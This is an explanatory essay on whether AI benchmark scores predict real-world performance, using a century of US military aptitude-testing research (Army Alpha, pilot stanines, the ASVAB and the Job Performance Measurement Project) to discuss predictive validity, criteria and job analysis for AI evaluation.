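# Do AI benchmark scores predict performance in the field? Lessons from military personnel testing

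## What it means for a test score to predict performance

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and buyers use to compare AI systems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and treated each as a task plus a metric. In GSM8K, one of their examples, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and a system earns credit when its short answer exactly matches the correct one. AI companies promote new models with coding benchmark scores, and their customers use the same scores to choose which tools to buy, as Ganhotra pointed out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026).

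Suppose a hospital wants a system that summarizes patients' records for the next shift. A summary that omits an allergy could kill someone, and the vendor's main evidence for its system is a high score on medical licensing questions. The hospital needs to know whether systems that score higher on these questions make fewer dangerous mistakes in summaries, and how many mistakes to expect from a system with this score.

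Psychologists who work on personnel selection call this a question of predictive validity. The hospital is asking it about AI systems, and the US armed forces have studied it in recruits for about a century.

### Predictors, criteria and two kinds of validity

The predictor is the score used to make the forecast, such as a recruit's aptitude test score or an AI system's benchmark score. The criterion is the measure of real performance that researchers check the forecast against. For a pilot cadet, it might be graduation from flight school, and for the hospital's system, the rate of serious errors that doctors find in its summaries. Predictive validity is how well the predictor forecasts a criterion measured later. Researchers usually express it as a validity coefficient, which is the correlation between the two and runs from -1 to 1. At 0 the two have no straight-line relationship, and at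 1 you can calculate either one exactly from the other.

Most of the difficulty in showing that a test predicts job performance lies in the criterion, the measure of performance that test scores are compared with, because job performance can't be counted the way correct answers can. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a study of how the US military services measure job performance, treats the soundness of the criterion as more important than the size of the correlation. A strong correlation with a poor measure of the job is weak evidence that the test predicts how well people do the job.

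Reliability is how closely a score would repeat if someone made the measurement again, and it matters for both the predictor and the criterion. When Marine Corps riflemen took a set of hands-on tests more than once, their land navigation scores repeated fairly well (a correlation of .73 between occasions), but their hand grenade scores barely did (.25). No aptitude test could predict the grenade scores well, because even grenade scores from another occasion barely predicted them. High reliability is not enough, though, because a benchmark can give the same result run after run and still leave out much of what it should cover (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

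Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A test can have construct validity without predictive validity. For example, an arithmetic test may measure arithmetic very well without predicting how well someone drives a truck. A test can also predict performance on a task without measuring the ability to do it. *The Aviation Psychology Program in the Army Air Forces* (Flanagan, 1948) reported that a test of general information, which included facts about flying, was one of the two best printed predictors of success in wartime pilot training. It presumably worked because men who knew such facts were keener on aviation or had spent more time around it.

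Bean and colleagues list predictive validity among several kinds of evidence for construct validity, while *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) puts it under criterion validity, next to concurrent validity, for which researchers collect the score and the criterion at about the same time. For the hospital, the practical difference is that a record of benchmark scores and the errors that followed would be direct evidence of whether scores predict errors, while evidence that a benchmark measures medical knowledge is encouraging but indirect.

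### What a correlation of .40 looks like

The National Research Council illustrated what a validity coefficient means in practice with a hypothetical group of 400 people, each with a test score and a later job performance rating.

| Test score | Unacceptable performance | Adequate | Above average | Superior | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 47 | 40 | 11 | 2 | 100 |
| Middle | 16 | 144 | 24 | 16 | 200 |
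| High | 2 | 53 | 30 | 15 | 100 |
| All | 65 | 237 | 65 | 33 | 400 |

Of the 100 people with low scores, 47 perform unacceptably, compared with 2 of the 100 with high scores. If the test levels are numbered 1 to 3 and the performance levels 1 to 4, the correlation between them is .40, which the National Research Council considered unremarkable for a real study.

A modest correlation can be very useful to an employer with plenty of applicants and a strong reason to avoid failures. With a coefficient of .40, test scores account for only 16 percent of the variation in performance by the usual statistical measure, the square of the coefficient. Yet an employer who took everyone would get 65 unacceptable performers in 400, or 16 percent. Turning away the low scorers would reduce that to 18 in 300, or 6 percent, and taking only high scorers would reduce it to 2 percent.

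It also gives the wrong prediction for many people. Of the 100 low scorers, 53 would have done at least adequate work, and 18 of the 33 superior performers had low or middle scores. With a correlation of .40, many predictions will be too high and many too low.

The table can also be used to make forecasts. An expectancy table gives the estimated chance of reaching a given level on the job for each test score. Here, 53 percent of low scorers, 92 percent of middle scorers and 98 percent of high scorers reach "adequate" or better. A regression line predicts average performance, in this example as 1.265 plus 0.45 times the test score. That gives 1.72 for a low scorer and 2.62 for a high scorer. The true averages in the table are 1.68 and 2.58, so the line fits well. But an average doesn't show that 2 in 100 high scorers fail, which is the outcome the hospital is afraid of.

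The correlation also leaves out the overall level of performance. It depends on how people compare with one another, so it would not change if everyone did worse by the same amount. If all 400 people dropped one performance level, the correlation would still be .40, but 55 of the 100 high scorers would fall short of adequate. A correlation may be enough for choosing between two systems, but deciding whether the better one is good enough to use at all requires an expectancy table based on enough cases. In a real study, 2 failures in 100 would be too few to estimate a failure rate reliably.

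### US military testing since 1917

Large-scale military testing began when the United States entered the First World War. Robert Yerkes, then president of the American Psychological Association, chaired a committee that met from May to July 1917 to design tests for recruits. Zeidner and Drucker (1988) describe the two resulting group tests in *Behavioral Science in the Army*. Army Alpha was a written test in eight parts, on subjects such as vocabulary, arithmetic and analogies. Army Beta used pictures, for men who could not read or who had failed Alpha. Yerkes's staff had tested 1,726,966 men by the end of January 1919, though the official history of the ASVAB, the test in use today, gives a total of about 1.5 million.

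Commanders received the scores to help them assign men and choose noncommissioned officers. Some camps gave the psychologists rooms and then ignored them, others were openly hostile, and the Army investigated the program three times.

The worst damage came after the war, from a claim about construct validity. Yerkes held that the tests measured inborn intelligence. Some Beta items asked recruits to draw the missing part of a picture, such as the net on a tennis court or the horn on a phonograph, which put poor men and new immigrants who had never seen these things at a disadvantage. Psychologists nevertheless read the average scores by country of origin as evidence of inherited differences. Zeidner and Drucker, drawing on the critic Stephen Jay Gould, report that speakers in Congress repeatedly cited the Army data in the debates that led to the Immigration Restriction Act of 1924. Even if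 the scores had helped the Army place soldiers, that could not have supported the claim about inheritance.

In the Second World War the Army Air Forces ran a program much closer to a modern validation study. Before the war they had selected pilots by requiring two years of college, a physical examination and an interview with a flight surgeon, but this method could not fill the new quotas. *Stanines*, the Aviation Psychology Program's summary of its work from 1941 to 1946, describes the replacement. Psychologists and pilot-training specialists listed the aptitudes that a cadet seemed to need. The psychologists wrote tests for these aptitudes and gave the tests to large groups of cadets before any training. When the classes finished, they compared test scores with training records, kept the tests on which high scorers had succeeded more often, and discarded the rest.

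Some of the surviving tests were on paper, and others used apparatus to measure things like coordination. Each man's results were combined into separate scores for pilot, navigator and bombardier, called stanines, which ran from 1 to 9. Among cadets with a pilot stanine of 9, 4% failed primary pilot training, compared with 77% of those with a stanine of 1.

In 1943 the psychologists proposed sending about a thousand applicants into pilot training regardless of their scores. Several officers objected, some because the study might reveal serious defects in procedures that seemed to be working. The Air Staff approved it anyway, and 1,143 men entered preflight school with orders that did not distinguish them from other cadets. Flanagan reports that 265 of them, or 23 percent, became pilots. Roughly half of the men with a stanine of 7 finished the course, compared with about a quarter of those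 with a 4 or 5 and none of those with a 1. This evidence is unusually good because the services could see what became of men they would normally have rejected.

All of this concerned training, but the program's purpose was to find men who would do well in combat. Three detachments of psychologists went to the European and Pacific theaters to collect bombing errors, aerial victories, accidents, performance ratings and other measures. These measures correlated only weakly with the test scores. The Aviation Psychology Program attributed this to the difficulty of measuring combat proficiency, since a bombing error depends on wind, visibility, enemy fire and the rest of the crew, and a fighter pilot's victories depend on how many enemy planes he meets. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, because the correlations would also have been small if the tests had failed to predict combat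 performance.

After the war, each service used its own screening tests until 1950, when they all adopted the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT). They still used their own batteries to assign recruits to jobs. The Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB) was introduced in 1968 as part of a student testing program. In 1974 the Defense Department decided that every service should use it both to screen applicants and to assign them to jobs, and all of them have done so since 1976. *Predicting Readiness for Military Service* (Sellman, 2004) describes the ASVAB as ten tests, ranging from word knowledge to electronics and mechanical comprehension. The AFQT is now a score computed from four of these tests, two verbal and two mathematical, and it is the main aptitude screen for enlistment. The services combine the ASVAB tests in other ways to decide who qualifies for which job.

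### Why so much of the evidence is military

A validity study requires many people's scores on the same test and a later measure of how well they did the job. Most civilian employers struggle to get both because they hire a few people at a time for any one job and lose track of those who leave.

The armed forces give every applicant the same battery of tests. According to Sellman, more than 400,000 people took it in 2003, when the services were recruiting about 200,000 people a year for active duty and 150,000 for the reserves. Most applicants are recent high school graduates with little work history, so the services rely on aptitude scores and schooling instead. The same scores help place people in jobs as different as clerical work, field artillery and electronics repair, so researchers can check whether a test that predicts performance well in one job also predicts it in another.

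Following recruits afterwards is also easier. The services promote sergeants from the ranks rather than hiring them from outside, so the organization that holds a recruit's test score also has records of their later career. Sellman, for example, reported that about 80 percent of recruits with a high school diploma complete their first three years, compared with about 50 percent of those without one. Zeidner and Drucker, who spent decades at the Army's research institute, thought that no other organization had as many job-related validity studies. They were hardly neutral, but the scale of the testing makes their claim believable.

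For most of this period the services checked their tests against training grades, because those grades were credible, reasonably reliable and already on file. Training grades came mainly from written tests of knowledge, as the National Research Council noted, so the studies often showed only that one written test could predict another. Dissatisfaction with this led to the Joint-Service Job Performance Measurement (JPM) Project of the 1980s, which checked the ASVAB against scored performance on samples of real job tasks.

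### The same question for AI benchmarks

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes benchmarks as proxies, because nobody can try a system on every input it will meet in use and a sample of tasks has to represent the rest. Whether the sample does so is a factual question, as it was for stanines, but *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) concludes that researchers rarely validate benchmarks against the deployment outcomes that the scores supposedly represent. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks. In one of the more direct checks, Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, gave 23 models four well-known tests of commonsense reasoning and eight other tasks that should draw on the same skills. Once the analysis allowed for model size and performance on other benchmarks, the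 commonsense scores consistently improved predictions for only a few of the eight. Those eight tasks were also test items, so results on them are closer to a training grade than to job performance. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves criterion validity out of its framework because no established gold-standard measure exists for the behaviors it covers.

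Models also differ from recruits in ways that affect every step of a validity study. A model may have trained on the benchmark's own questions, and slightly rewording a question can change the model's answer. Scores within a model family tend to move together, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) had to allow for this when comparing 53 models from 31 families. Even 53 models is a tiny sample next to a year's intake of recruits. A developer can alter a model after the test. A single model can also do the work of thousands of people at once, repeating the same mistake everywhere. Researchers disagree about how far methods built for testing humans apply to models.

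## What US military studies found about test scores and job performance

The fullest evidence on whether a written test predicts job performance comes from the JPM Project, which grew out of a mistake in scoring the ASVAB. The norms used to convert raw scores to percentiles were wrong, and they inflated the scores of people who enlisted between 1976 and 1980. The services thought about 20 percent of these recruits were in Category IV, the lowest group they could accept, with AFQT scores from the 10th to the 30th percentile. The true figure was closer to 50 percent, according to the National Research Council.

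According to the Official ASVAB website, Congress was concerned in the late 1970s that the services were spending heavily to recruit high scorers without much evidence that they did better work. Training grades, the usual evidence for the test, no longer convinced people. The services typically set minimum scores so that at least 90 percent of recruits would pass the regular course, but recruits who passed still had to turn job knowledge into skill.

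### How the services built hands-on tests

The project's designers treated a job as a set of tasks and a task as a series of steps. They took the tasks from existing military material, such as the Army's Soldier's Manuals and the Air Force's surveys of what people in each job do. A soldier might have to change a tire or dismantle a claymore mine while an examiner marked each step pass or fail. The people tested were in their first enlistment and had at least six months' experience in the job.

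Some employers use work samples like these to choose among applicants. Few recruits have done the job before, so the JPM Project instead used the work samples as the criterion, meaning the measure of job performance that test scores were supposed to predict.

The JPM designers deliberately focused on what people can do and left out motivation, which affects what they will do from day to day, because the AFQT measures cognitive skills and has little to do with motivation. This gave any predictive value the AFQT had a reasonable chance of appearing in the results. However, the main JPM results describe how people perform when an examiner is watching, which may differ from how they work on an ordinary day.

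The services also chose the jobs selectively, rather than at random, from more than 600. They looked for jobs that were important, had enough people at a small number of bases, and consisted of measurable tasks. They also wanted a reasonable spread across the aptitudes that the ASVAB covers. Work that is hard to score is probably underrepresented as a result.

### The AFQT in 23 jobs

In 1989 the Defense Department gave Congress results for 23 jobs. The correlation between AFQT scores and hands-on performance ranged from .10 to .49, with a median of .26. These figures probably understate how well the test would predict performance among all applicants, because the services had already turned away many low scorers. After a correction for this range restriction, the correlations ranged from .13 to .67, with a median of .38. The National Research Council judged that a correlation of that size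 has considerable practical value.

The table gives results for nine of the jobs. An aptitude composite is the combination of ASVAB tests that a service uses for a particular group of jobs. The Defense Department reported composite results only for the Army and Marine Corps.

| Job | AFQT, observed | AFQT, corrected | Composite, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine gunner (Marine Corps) | .49 | .66 | .68 |
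| Rifleman (Marine Corps) | .40 | .55 | .62 |
| Administrative specialist (Army) | .35 | .49 | .50 |
| Avionic communications specialist (Air Force) | .32 | .67 | not reported |
| Medical specialist (Army) | .28 | .46 | .57 |
| Military police (Army) | .23 | .49 | .57 |
| Radioman (Navy) | .22 | .15 | not reported |
| Vehicle and generator mechanic (Army) | .13 | .13 | .28 |
| Air traffic controller (Air Force) | .10 | .16 | not reported |

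Across 13 Army and Marine Corps jobs, the composites had a median corrected correlation of .50, compared with .46 for the AFQT. Choosing the tests to suit the job therefore added only about .04, but the composite did better than the AFQT in all 13 jobs. The AFQT figure of .38 covers all 23 jobs, so it isn't directly comparable with the composites' .50.

Some of the differences between jobs are due to chance, because the correlation for each job comes from a limited number of people. But some make sense given the work involved. For the Army's vehicle mechanics, the best single predictor in the ASVAB was the test of auto and shop knowledge, with an observed correlation of .26, and the verbal and mathematical tests predicted relatively poorly. For administrative specialists, mathematics knowledge was the best predictor, at .31, and the technical tests were the worst. For infantrymen, all eight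 of the tests compared predicted about equally well, with correlations between .20 and .27. The National Research Council picked these three jobs to illustrate the contrast, and warned that many jobs looked more alike.

The correlation also depends on how much each task counts toward the performance score. The Marine Corps gave 60 percent of a rifleman's total score to 12 basic duties, 25 percent to live firing with a rifle, and 15 percent to harder versions of two of the basic duties. The ASVAB composite for infantry jobs correlated .51 with land navigation, .13 with live firing and .02 with throwing hand grenades. If the Marines had given more weight to navigation and less to live firing, the ASVAB would have looked like a better predictor of a rifleman's performance, even with the same scores on every task. A hospital that wants to know whether a benchmark predicts good summaries also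 has to decide how much a missing allergy counts compared with a clumsy sentence.

### Comparing job performance with school grades

Correlations with training school grades are usually higher, at about .55 to .60 after correction. The ASVAB may predict training much better than it predicts job performance, but these figures can't establish that. The studies of grades cover different jobs and different recruits, and they usually use the composite score for the job, whereas the .38 is for the AFQT. Grades also come mainly from written tests, so anything that helps a person on such tests in general will raise both the ASVAB score and the grade.

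For a fairer comparison, researchers gave the same people in the 13 Army and Marine Corps jobs both a hands-on test and a written job-knowledge test. The same aptitude composite was a useful predictor of both, but it correlated more strongly with the written test in all 13 jobs. So the type of test used to measure job performance does seem to matter.

The type of performance test mattered more for some recruits than for others. Among nonminority recruits, the average observed correlation between the ASVAB selection composite and performance was .43 for written tests and .29 for hands-on tests. Among Black recruits, the averages were .26 and .22. Based on written tests alone, the ASVAB would have seemed to work much better for nonminority recruits than for Black recruits, but the hands-on results were fairly close. A single prediction equation for all recruits tended to overestimate Black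 recruits' hands-on performance slightly, by about a tenth of a standard deviation in the jobs with the largest samples. Many of the samples were small, though, and 7 of the 21 jobs in the comparison had hands-on results for fewer than 25 minority recruits.

### Aptitude and experience

The Defense Department also used the hands-on results to compare aptitude with experience. It put the scores from all 23 jobs on a common scale (average 50, standard deviation 10) and grouped 7,093 people by AFQT category and time in service. People with more experience did better in every AFQT category, and people in higher categories did better at every level of experience.

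People in aptitude Category IV with more than three years' service scored slightly lower on job performance, on average, than people in Categories I and II (the 65th percentile and above) in their first year. Attracting high scorers costs money, and a result like this helps the services judge what they get in return.

The comparison uses different people at each stage of service, so it doesn't track anyone's progress, and the later groups leave out those who had already left. It also averages results across very different jobs, though the National Research Council found the same general pattern in the detailed results for each job.

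### Project A and the parts of a job that aptitude tests miss

Project A, the Army's part of the work, started in 1982. In 1985 researchers assessed about 9,500 soldiers in 19 jobs using written tests, performance ratings and personnel records, with hands-on tests in nine of the jobs. They also tried new predictors, including tests of spatial ability and questionnaires about temperament and vocational interests.

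*Improving the Selection, Classification, and Utilization of Army Enlisted Personnel* (Campbell and Zook, 1991) describes how researchers reduced these many measures to five performance factors. Core technical proficiency is skill at the tasks specific to a job, and general soldiering proficiency is skill at common tasks such as first aid and navigation. Scores for both combine hands-on and written tests. The score for effort and leadership comes mostly from supervisor and peer ratings, along with awards. The score for personal discipline combines ratings with disciplinary actions and speed of promotion, and the score for physical fitness and military bearing combines ratings with a fitness score. The same five factors fit all nine jobs reasonably well.

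The next table shows how well the ASVAB and the temperament questionnaire predicted each factor, separately and together. The figures are averages over the nine jobs, corrected for range restriction.

| Performance factor | ASVAB | Temperament | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core technical proficiency | .63 | .25 | .63 |
| General soldiering proficiency | .65 | .25 | .66 |
| Effort and leadership | .31 | .33 | .42 |
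| Personal discipline | .16 | .32 | .35 |
| Physical fitness and military bearing | .20 | .37 | .41 |

The ASVAB predicted technical skill well but discipline poorly. Adding temperament measures barely improved prediction of the two kinds of proficiency, but it raised the correlation with performance by .11 for effort, .19 for discipline and .21 for fitness and bearing. Vocational interests added only .03 or .04 on those three factors. A high AFQT score is therefore fairly good evidence that a soldier can do the work, but little evidence that the soldier will stay out of trouble.

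Project A's correlation of .63 for technical proficiency is far above the .38 from the JPM Project, partly because the measures differ. Project A combined four ASVAB scores in the way that best predicted performance, and its measure of performance included written tests. When the researchers statistically removed the part of that measure that reflected skill at written tests, the .63 fell to .47, and the .65 for general soldiering fell to .49. The shared written format therefore accounts for some of the correlation, but most of it remains. The relationship also seems to last. The Official ASVAB site gives a correlation of .69 between ASVAB composites and core technical proficiency among soldiers in their second tour, though the performance measure again included written tests.

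The temperament results need more caution. Soldiers filled in the questionnaires at about the time the researchers measured their performance, so the results show only concurrent validity. Applicants who want to get in might answer differently. To test whether scores predicted later performance, the Army gave the new tests to about 49,000 recruits as they entered in 1986 and 1987, and later measured the performance of some of them. Despite its control over its people, the Army lost much of the sample along the way. Oppler, McCloy and colleagues, in *Exploring the Limits in Personnel Selection and Classification*, report that of 6,815 soldiers who took the later performance measures, 3,163 had complete data.

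### Crews

The JPM Project tested people one at a time, but crews do much of the military's work, and a crew might make up for a weak member or fail because of one. RAND, a research organization that works extensively for the US military, studied group performance among Army signal operators, who set up the radio links between units. Winkler, Fernandez and Polich (1992), in *Effect of Aptitude on the Performance of Army Communications Operators*, formed 240 three-person groups from new graduates of the Army's signal school and 84 from soldiers in active units. Two members of each group ran terminals and the third ran a relay between them. Each group had to get a network running in a realistic simulator within a time limit. The researchers assigned people to groups so that average aptitude would vary.

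The researchers then estimated how the chance of success changed with a group's average AFQT score, allowing for education, experience and background. The model predicted that 63 percent of groups from active units would succeed if their average was in the middle of Category IIIA (the 50th to 64th percentile), and 47 percent if it was in the middle of Category IIIB (the 31st to 49th percentile). Each additional member who scored at or above the 50th percentile raised the chance of success by about 8 percentage points, which suggests that a crew's success doesn't depend only on its best member.

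In a second exercise, 187 groups of new graduates had to find six faults in a network. The model predicted that 60 percent of groups at the higher level would find at least two faults, compared with 43 percent at the lower level. Differences on individual tasks, such as setting up a terminal or aligning a radio, were only about 5 to 8 percentage points per AFQT category. The differences were probably larger for crews because several people had to do their parts correctly for the network to work.

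RAND's *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System Operators* (Orvis, Childress and Polich, 1992) found a similar effect using written tests and simulated air battles. Operators with higher AFQT scores destroyed more hostile aircraft, lost less of what they were defending and used their missiles more efficiently. Moving up one AFQT category improved performance at least as much as an extra year of experience, which agrees with the JPM comparison.

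These were simulations, so they avoided much of the noise that made Second World War combat records hard to interpret, but they also left out the danger and confusion of combat. The equipment has also changed since then. Jennifer Kavanagh's 2005 RAND review, *Determinants of Productivity for Military Personnel*, already described most research on the subject as old and outdated, and recommended revisiting the question as military technology changed.

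### The same score in different jobs

These studies compare people with different scores who do the same work. In *Job Mismatch and Early Career Success*, Cullen, Dahl and De Thorpe (2025) instead compared people with the same score in different jobs. They followed 90,543 recruits who entered the Air Force between 2002 and 2006 and went into 134 jobs, for up to five years. They counted recruits as overqualified if their AFQT scores were above the average for their job, and underqualified if they were below it.

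A simple comparison would be misleading because recruits have some say in where they go, so a high scorer in an undemanding job may have asked for it. But assignments also depend on which training places are open and who else arrives that week, which are matters of chance. To isolate the role of chance, Cullen and colleagues simulated assignments. For each week and career field, they ranked recruits by AFQT score and available jobs by the usual scores of the people in them, then matched the two lists from the top down. They used the mismatch in these simulated assignments to estimate the effect of mismatch caused by timing.

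In an ordinary regression, overqualified recruits were slightly more likely to graduate from technical training, but in the estimates based on timing, 10 percentile points of overqualification reduced the chance of graduating by 1.5 percentage points. It also raised the share of recruits who left within three years for poor performance or misconduct by 4.9 points (the overall rate was 13.7 percent). It lowered the chance of both becoming eligible for promotion and having a perfect performance evaluation by 7.5 points (the average was 42 percent).

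Yet overqualified recruits did better on other measures. Their chance of becoming eligible for promotion and scoring above average on the job knowledge test rose by 3.8 percentage points, and their chance of promotion rose by 4.5 percentage points. Underqualified recruits showed roughly the reverse, being more likely to stay and less likely to be promoted. Cullen and colleagues think motivation is the likely reason. They couldn't observe it directly, but for each 10 points of overqualification, the civilian equivalents of recruits' jobs paid about 10 percent less.

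The estimates hold the recruit's own score fixed and vary the job, so they don't show that high scorers make worse airmen. Putting a recruit in an easier job looks like a success if the criterion is promotions but a failure if it is retention. The motivational explanation, that recruits are disappointed in their careers, probably doesn't apply to AI systems, but the choice of criterion can reverse a conclusion about them just as easily.

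### How often the higher scorer does better

Campbell and Zook wrote that Project A had definitively established that the ASVAB predicts job performance. But Horowitz, Roberts and Pechacek, in *Understanding and Managing Military Personnel Quality*, think the past fifty years of research have taught the services little about which personal attributes lead to superior performance. Both views can be right. There is strong evidence that higher scorers are better at set tasks on average, but that doesn't mean anyone can use the scores to pick out the people who will excel.

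A correlation of .38 means that if you choose two applicants at random, the one with the higher AFQT score will do better on the hands-on test about 62 percent of the time, assuming both sets of scores follow a bell curve. A coin toss would pick the better performer 50 percent of the time. Across the 23 jobs, the corrected correlations imply figures from about 54 percent for the Army's vehicle mechanics to about 73 percent for the Air Force's avionic communications specialists.

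The military services rely on test scores to predict job performance hundreds of thousands of times a year, so small gains add up, whereas a hospital choosing between two AI systems decides once and then gives all the work to the one it chose.

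## Defining the job and measuring field performance

The JPM researchers could check aptitude scores against job performance only because they had already defined what a rifleman or a radio operator does and how to score it. A hospital buying an AI system has no equivalent of the Soldier's Manual to define the system's work. The hospital has to define what the system should achieve, and choose a measurement that could show it falling short, before anyone can test whether a benchmark predicts its performance.

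### Stating the claim

A testable claim names the system, its users, the conditions they work in and the expected result. "The system will write good summaries" is too vague to test. The hospital might instead write that this version of the summarizer, used by night nurses with about two minutes to read each summary, will omit a recorded allergy in fewer than 1 in 10,000 summaries. The conditions matter because nurses with ten minutes might look back at the record and catch omissions that hurried nurses would miss, so good results from an unhurried pilot project wouldn't be enough to confirm the claim.

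The vendor's evidence is a score on licensing questions, and getting from that score to the hospital's claim takes several inferences. A validity argument sets out these inferences so that people can examine each one. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) follows the professional standards for educational and psychological testing in defining validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. On this definition, validity is a property of the interpretation rather than the benchmark itself, so the same score can be good evidence for a narrow claim and poor evidence for a broad one.

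Their example is a system that accurately solves problems from the International Math Olympiad, a competition for high school students. Someone might conclude that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. Anyone can check the textbook claim by giving the system the questions, and the two kinds of problem share many techniques. Expert reasoning is a construct, meaning something nobody can observe directly, and it includes abilities that Olympiad scores barely measure, such as adapting to unfamiliar situations. A claim needs stronger evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured.

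For the hospital, the argument would go roughly like this:

1. The system answered a high share of these licensing questions correctly.
2. It would do about as well on similar questions it had never encountered.
3. It therefore has the medical knowledge that the questions test.
4. A system with this knowledge will carry the important facts from a record into a summary.
5. It will still do so with tonight's records, and nurses will catch enough of the remaining mistakes.

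The vendor's score supports the first step and perhaps the second. The fourth step looks weakest, because a system could answer every question about penicillin correctly and still omit a penicillin allergy that appears once in 80 pages of notes. More exam questions wouldn't strengthen that step. The hospital could avoid steps 3 and 4 by giving the system old records and counting the omissions. It would then only need to show that results on old records carry over to live use.

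Salaudeen and colleagues think a benchmark can still be useful when it fails to support the most ambitious claim. A high licensing exam score might be decent evidence that the system can answer factual questions from staff. They also point out that these inferences now have legal weight. Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, so using a benchmark that measures the wrong thing could misclassify a model.

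### Breaking the job into tasks

Job analysis means finding out which tasks make up a job, under what conditions people do them, and which mistakes are most serious. In *Problems and Techniques*, Thorndike (1947) gave an unusually frank account of how the wartime Aviation Psychology Program analyzed jobs.

The psychologists began with training manuals, which were easy to get but described only in broad terms what a cadet should achieve. Instructors' comments on failing cadets seemed more promising. Many gave "poor judgment" as the reason for failure, but when the psychologists asked what this meant, the instructors described different mistakes, such as flying on into a storm instead of turning back, choosing a bad field for an emergency landing, or misperceiving the speed and position of another plane. A test for one of these would probably be useless for the others. Instructors could also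 pick their comments from a published list, and Thorndike suspected that once they wanted to fail a cadet, they made the case look clearer than it was.

Interviews worked better because the psychologists could follow up on anything unexpected, but it mattered whom they interviewed. Expert pilots had little first-hand experience of the difficulties, while cadets who had failed could describe them in detail but often blamed someone else. Later in the war, two officers from the program lived in the cadet barracks and took primary pilot training themselves, continuing somewhat past their first solo flights.

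Test results eventually provided a check on the job analysis. In primary pilot training, mechanical ability, spatial ability and interest in aviation best predicted success, while verbal, numerical and reasoning ability predicted almost nothing. For navigators, numerical ability and reasoning were among the best predictors, and coordination was almost useless. However, such a check can only cover abilities that someone has thought to test. Thorndike admitted that the program never developed a satisfactory system for analyzing jobs and relied largely on common sense.

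A hospital can use much the same sources. It can read its incident reports, ask nurses about handovers that went wrong, and send someone to watch a few night shifts. Part of the resulting list might look like this (the entries are invented).

| Task | Difficult condition | Costly error |
|---|---|---|
| Carry over allergies | The only mention is in an old letter | The summary omits the allergy |
| List current medicines | Two notes disagree | A drug that a doctor stopped appears as current |
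| Flag unfinished tests | A result arrives after the system writes the summary | Nobody follows up the result |
| Report what changed today | Staff have copied old text into new notes | An old problem appears to be new |

Licensing questions would reveal none of these errors, since they typically give the relevant facts in a short passage and list possible answers. The middle column is probably the most useful part of the exercise because it shows the hospital which records to include when it tests the system. A small random sample might contain no difficult ones.

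### How benchmark tasks differ from the job

For its part of the JPM Project, the Air Force listed the tasks in each job, sorted them into groups and sampled tasks at random from the groups (Laue, Teachout and Harville, 1992, *Assessing the Substitutability of Surrogate Measures of Job Performance*). Random sampling gives researchers reason to think that someone who does well on the sampled tasks would also do well on the others.

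Benchmark developers tend to start from tasks that they can collect in large numbers and score automatically, which helps explain why Bean and colleagues found so few complete real-world tasks in the 445 benchmarks they reviewed. Even when the tasks are real, the ones that are convenient to score may be unusual. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, consists of 500 issues (mostly bug reports) from 12 open-source software projects, and automated tests check each solution. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, studied these solutions in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). In its sample of issues, the programmers' original solutions changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with over 500 lines in the harder work METR had picked for an earlier comparison. If a company's programmers mostly build large new features, their work is more like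 the earlier comparison, and a SWE-bench score covers only their smaller tasks.

Some newer benchmarks start from the job. *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, uses O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their work activities. Its tasks are based on the work of people in 44 occupations, drawn from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, and cover most of the activities listed for those occupations. This is much closer to what the military services did, but it leaves out anything that isn't digital, and a list of activities contains little about working conditions. For example, it might include "summarize records" without mentioning that the worker has two minutes and the notes contradict each other.

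Benchmarks with similar aims can also produce very different scores. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* compares three that represent economically valuable work. In February 2026 their top scores were 4, 30 and 74 percent. One includes tasks such as making a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds from photographs. Another includes financial analysis, such as estimating what shareholders would receive if a company became a real estate investment trust. The three percentages may not be on a common scale, and newer models have probably raised them. But a buyer who knew only that a system had scored well on "real economic tasks" would have little idea how it would perform in a particular office.

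### The ultimate criterion

After listing tasks and errors, the hospital still needs a criterion, and the best one is usually unattainable. Thorndike used the term "ultimate criterion" for the final goal of selection or training. For a bombardier, this might be dropping bombs as precisely as possible on the assigned target on every combat mission, though even that was too simple because bombardiers also had to fire guns. No statistical method can identify the ultimate criterion, because there is no higher standard to check it against. People have to agree on it by argument, which Thorndike said could involve "prolonged and agonizing soul-searching."

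In practice, researchers use a measure that is available sooner. Thorndike called the first usable result an immediate criterion and later ones intermediate criteria. For a pilot, passing primary flight training was an immediate criterion, while gunnery scores from later stages of training and ratings from commanders in combat were intermediate ones. He counted commanders' ratings as intermediate because the Air Forces wanted good flying, and a superior officer's good opinion is only evidence of it.

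The wartime psychologists mostly settled for the immediate criterion. Damos (2019), in *Technical Review and Analysis of the Army Air Force Aviation Psychology Program*, confirms that they usually checked pilot tests against whether cadets passed primary flight training, although they sometimes used later stages. For navigators and bombardiers, they used whether cadets passed advanced training. Primary training was a sensible criterion for screening out pilots who would fail, since a man who failed it would never fly in combat. But this gives no reason to think that, among those who passed, men with higher test scores would be better in combat.

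### What happened when psychologists tried combat records

The Aviation Psychology Program sent psychologists to collect combat records. *Psychological research in the theatres of war* (Pronko, 1949), a review of the program's volume on this work, reports that 16 officers and 31 enlisted men took part in the five main projects.

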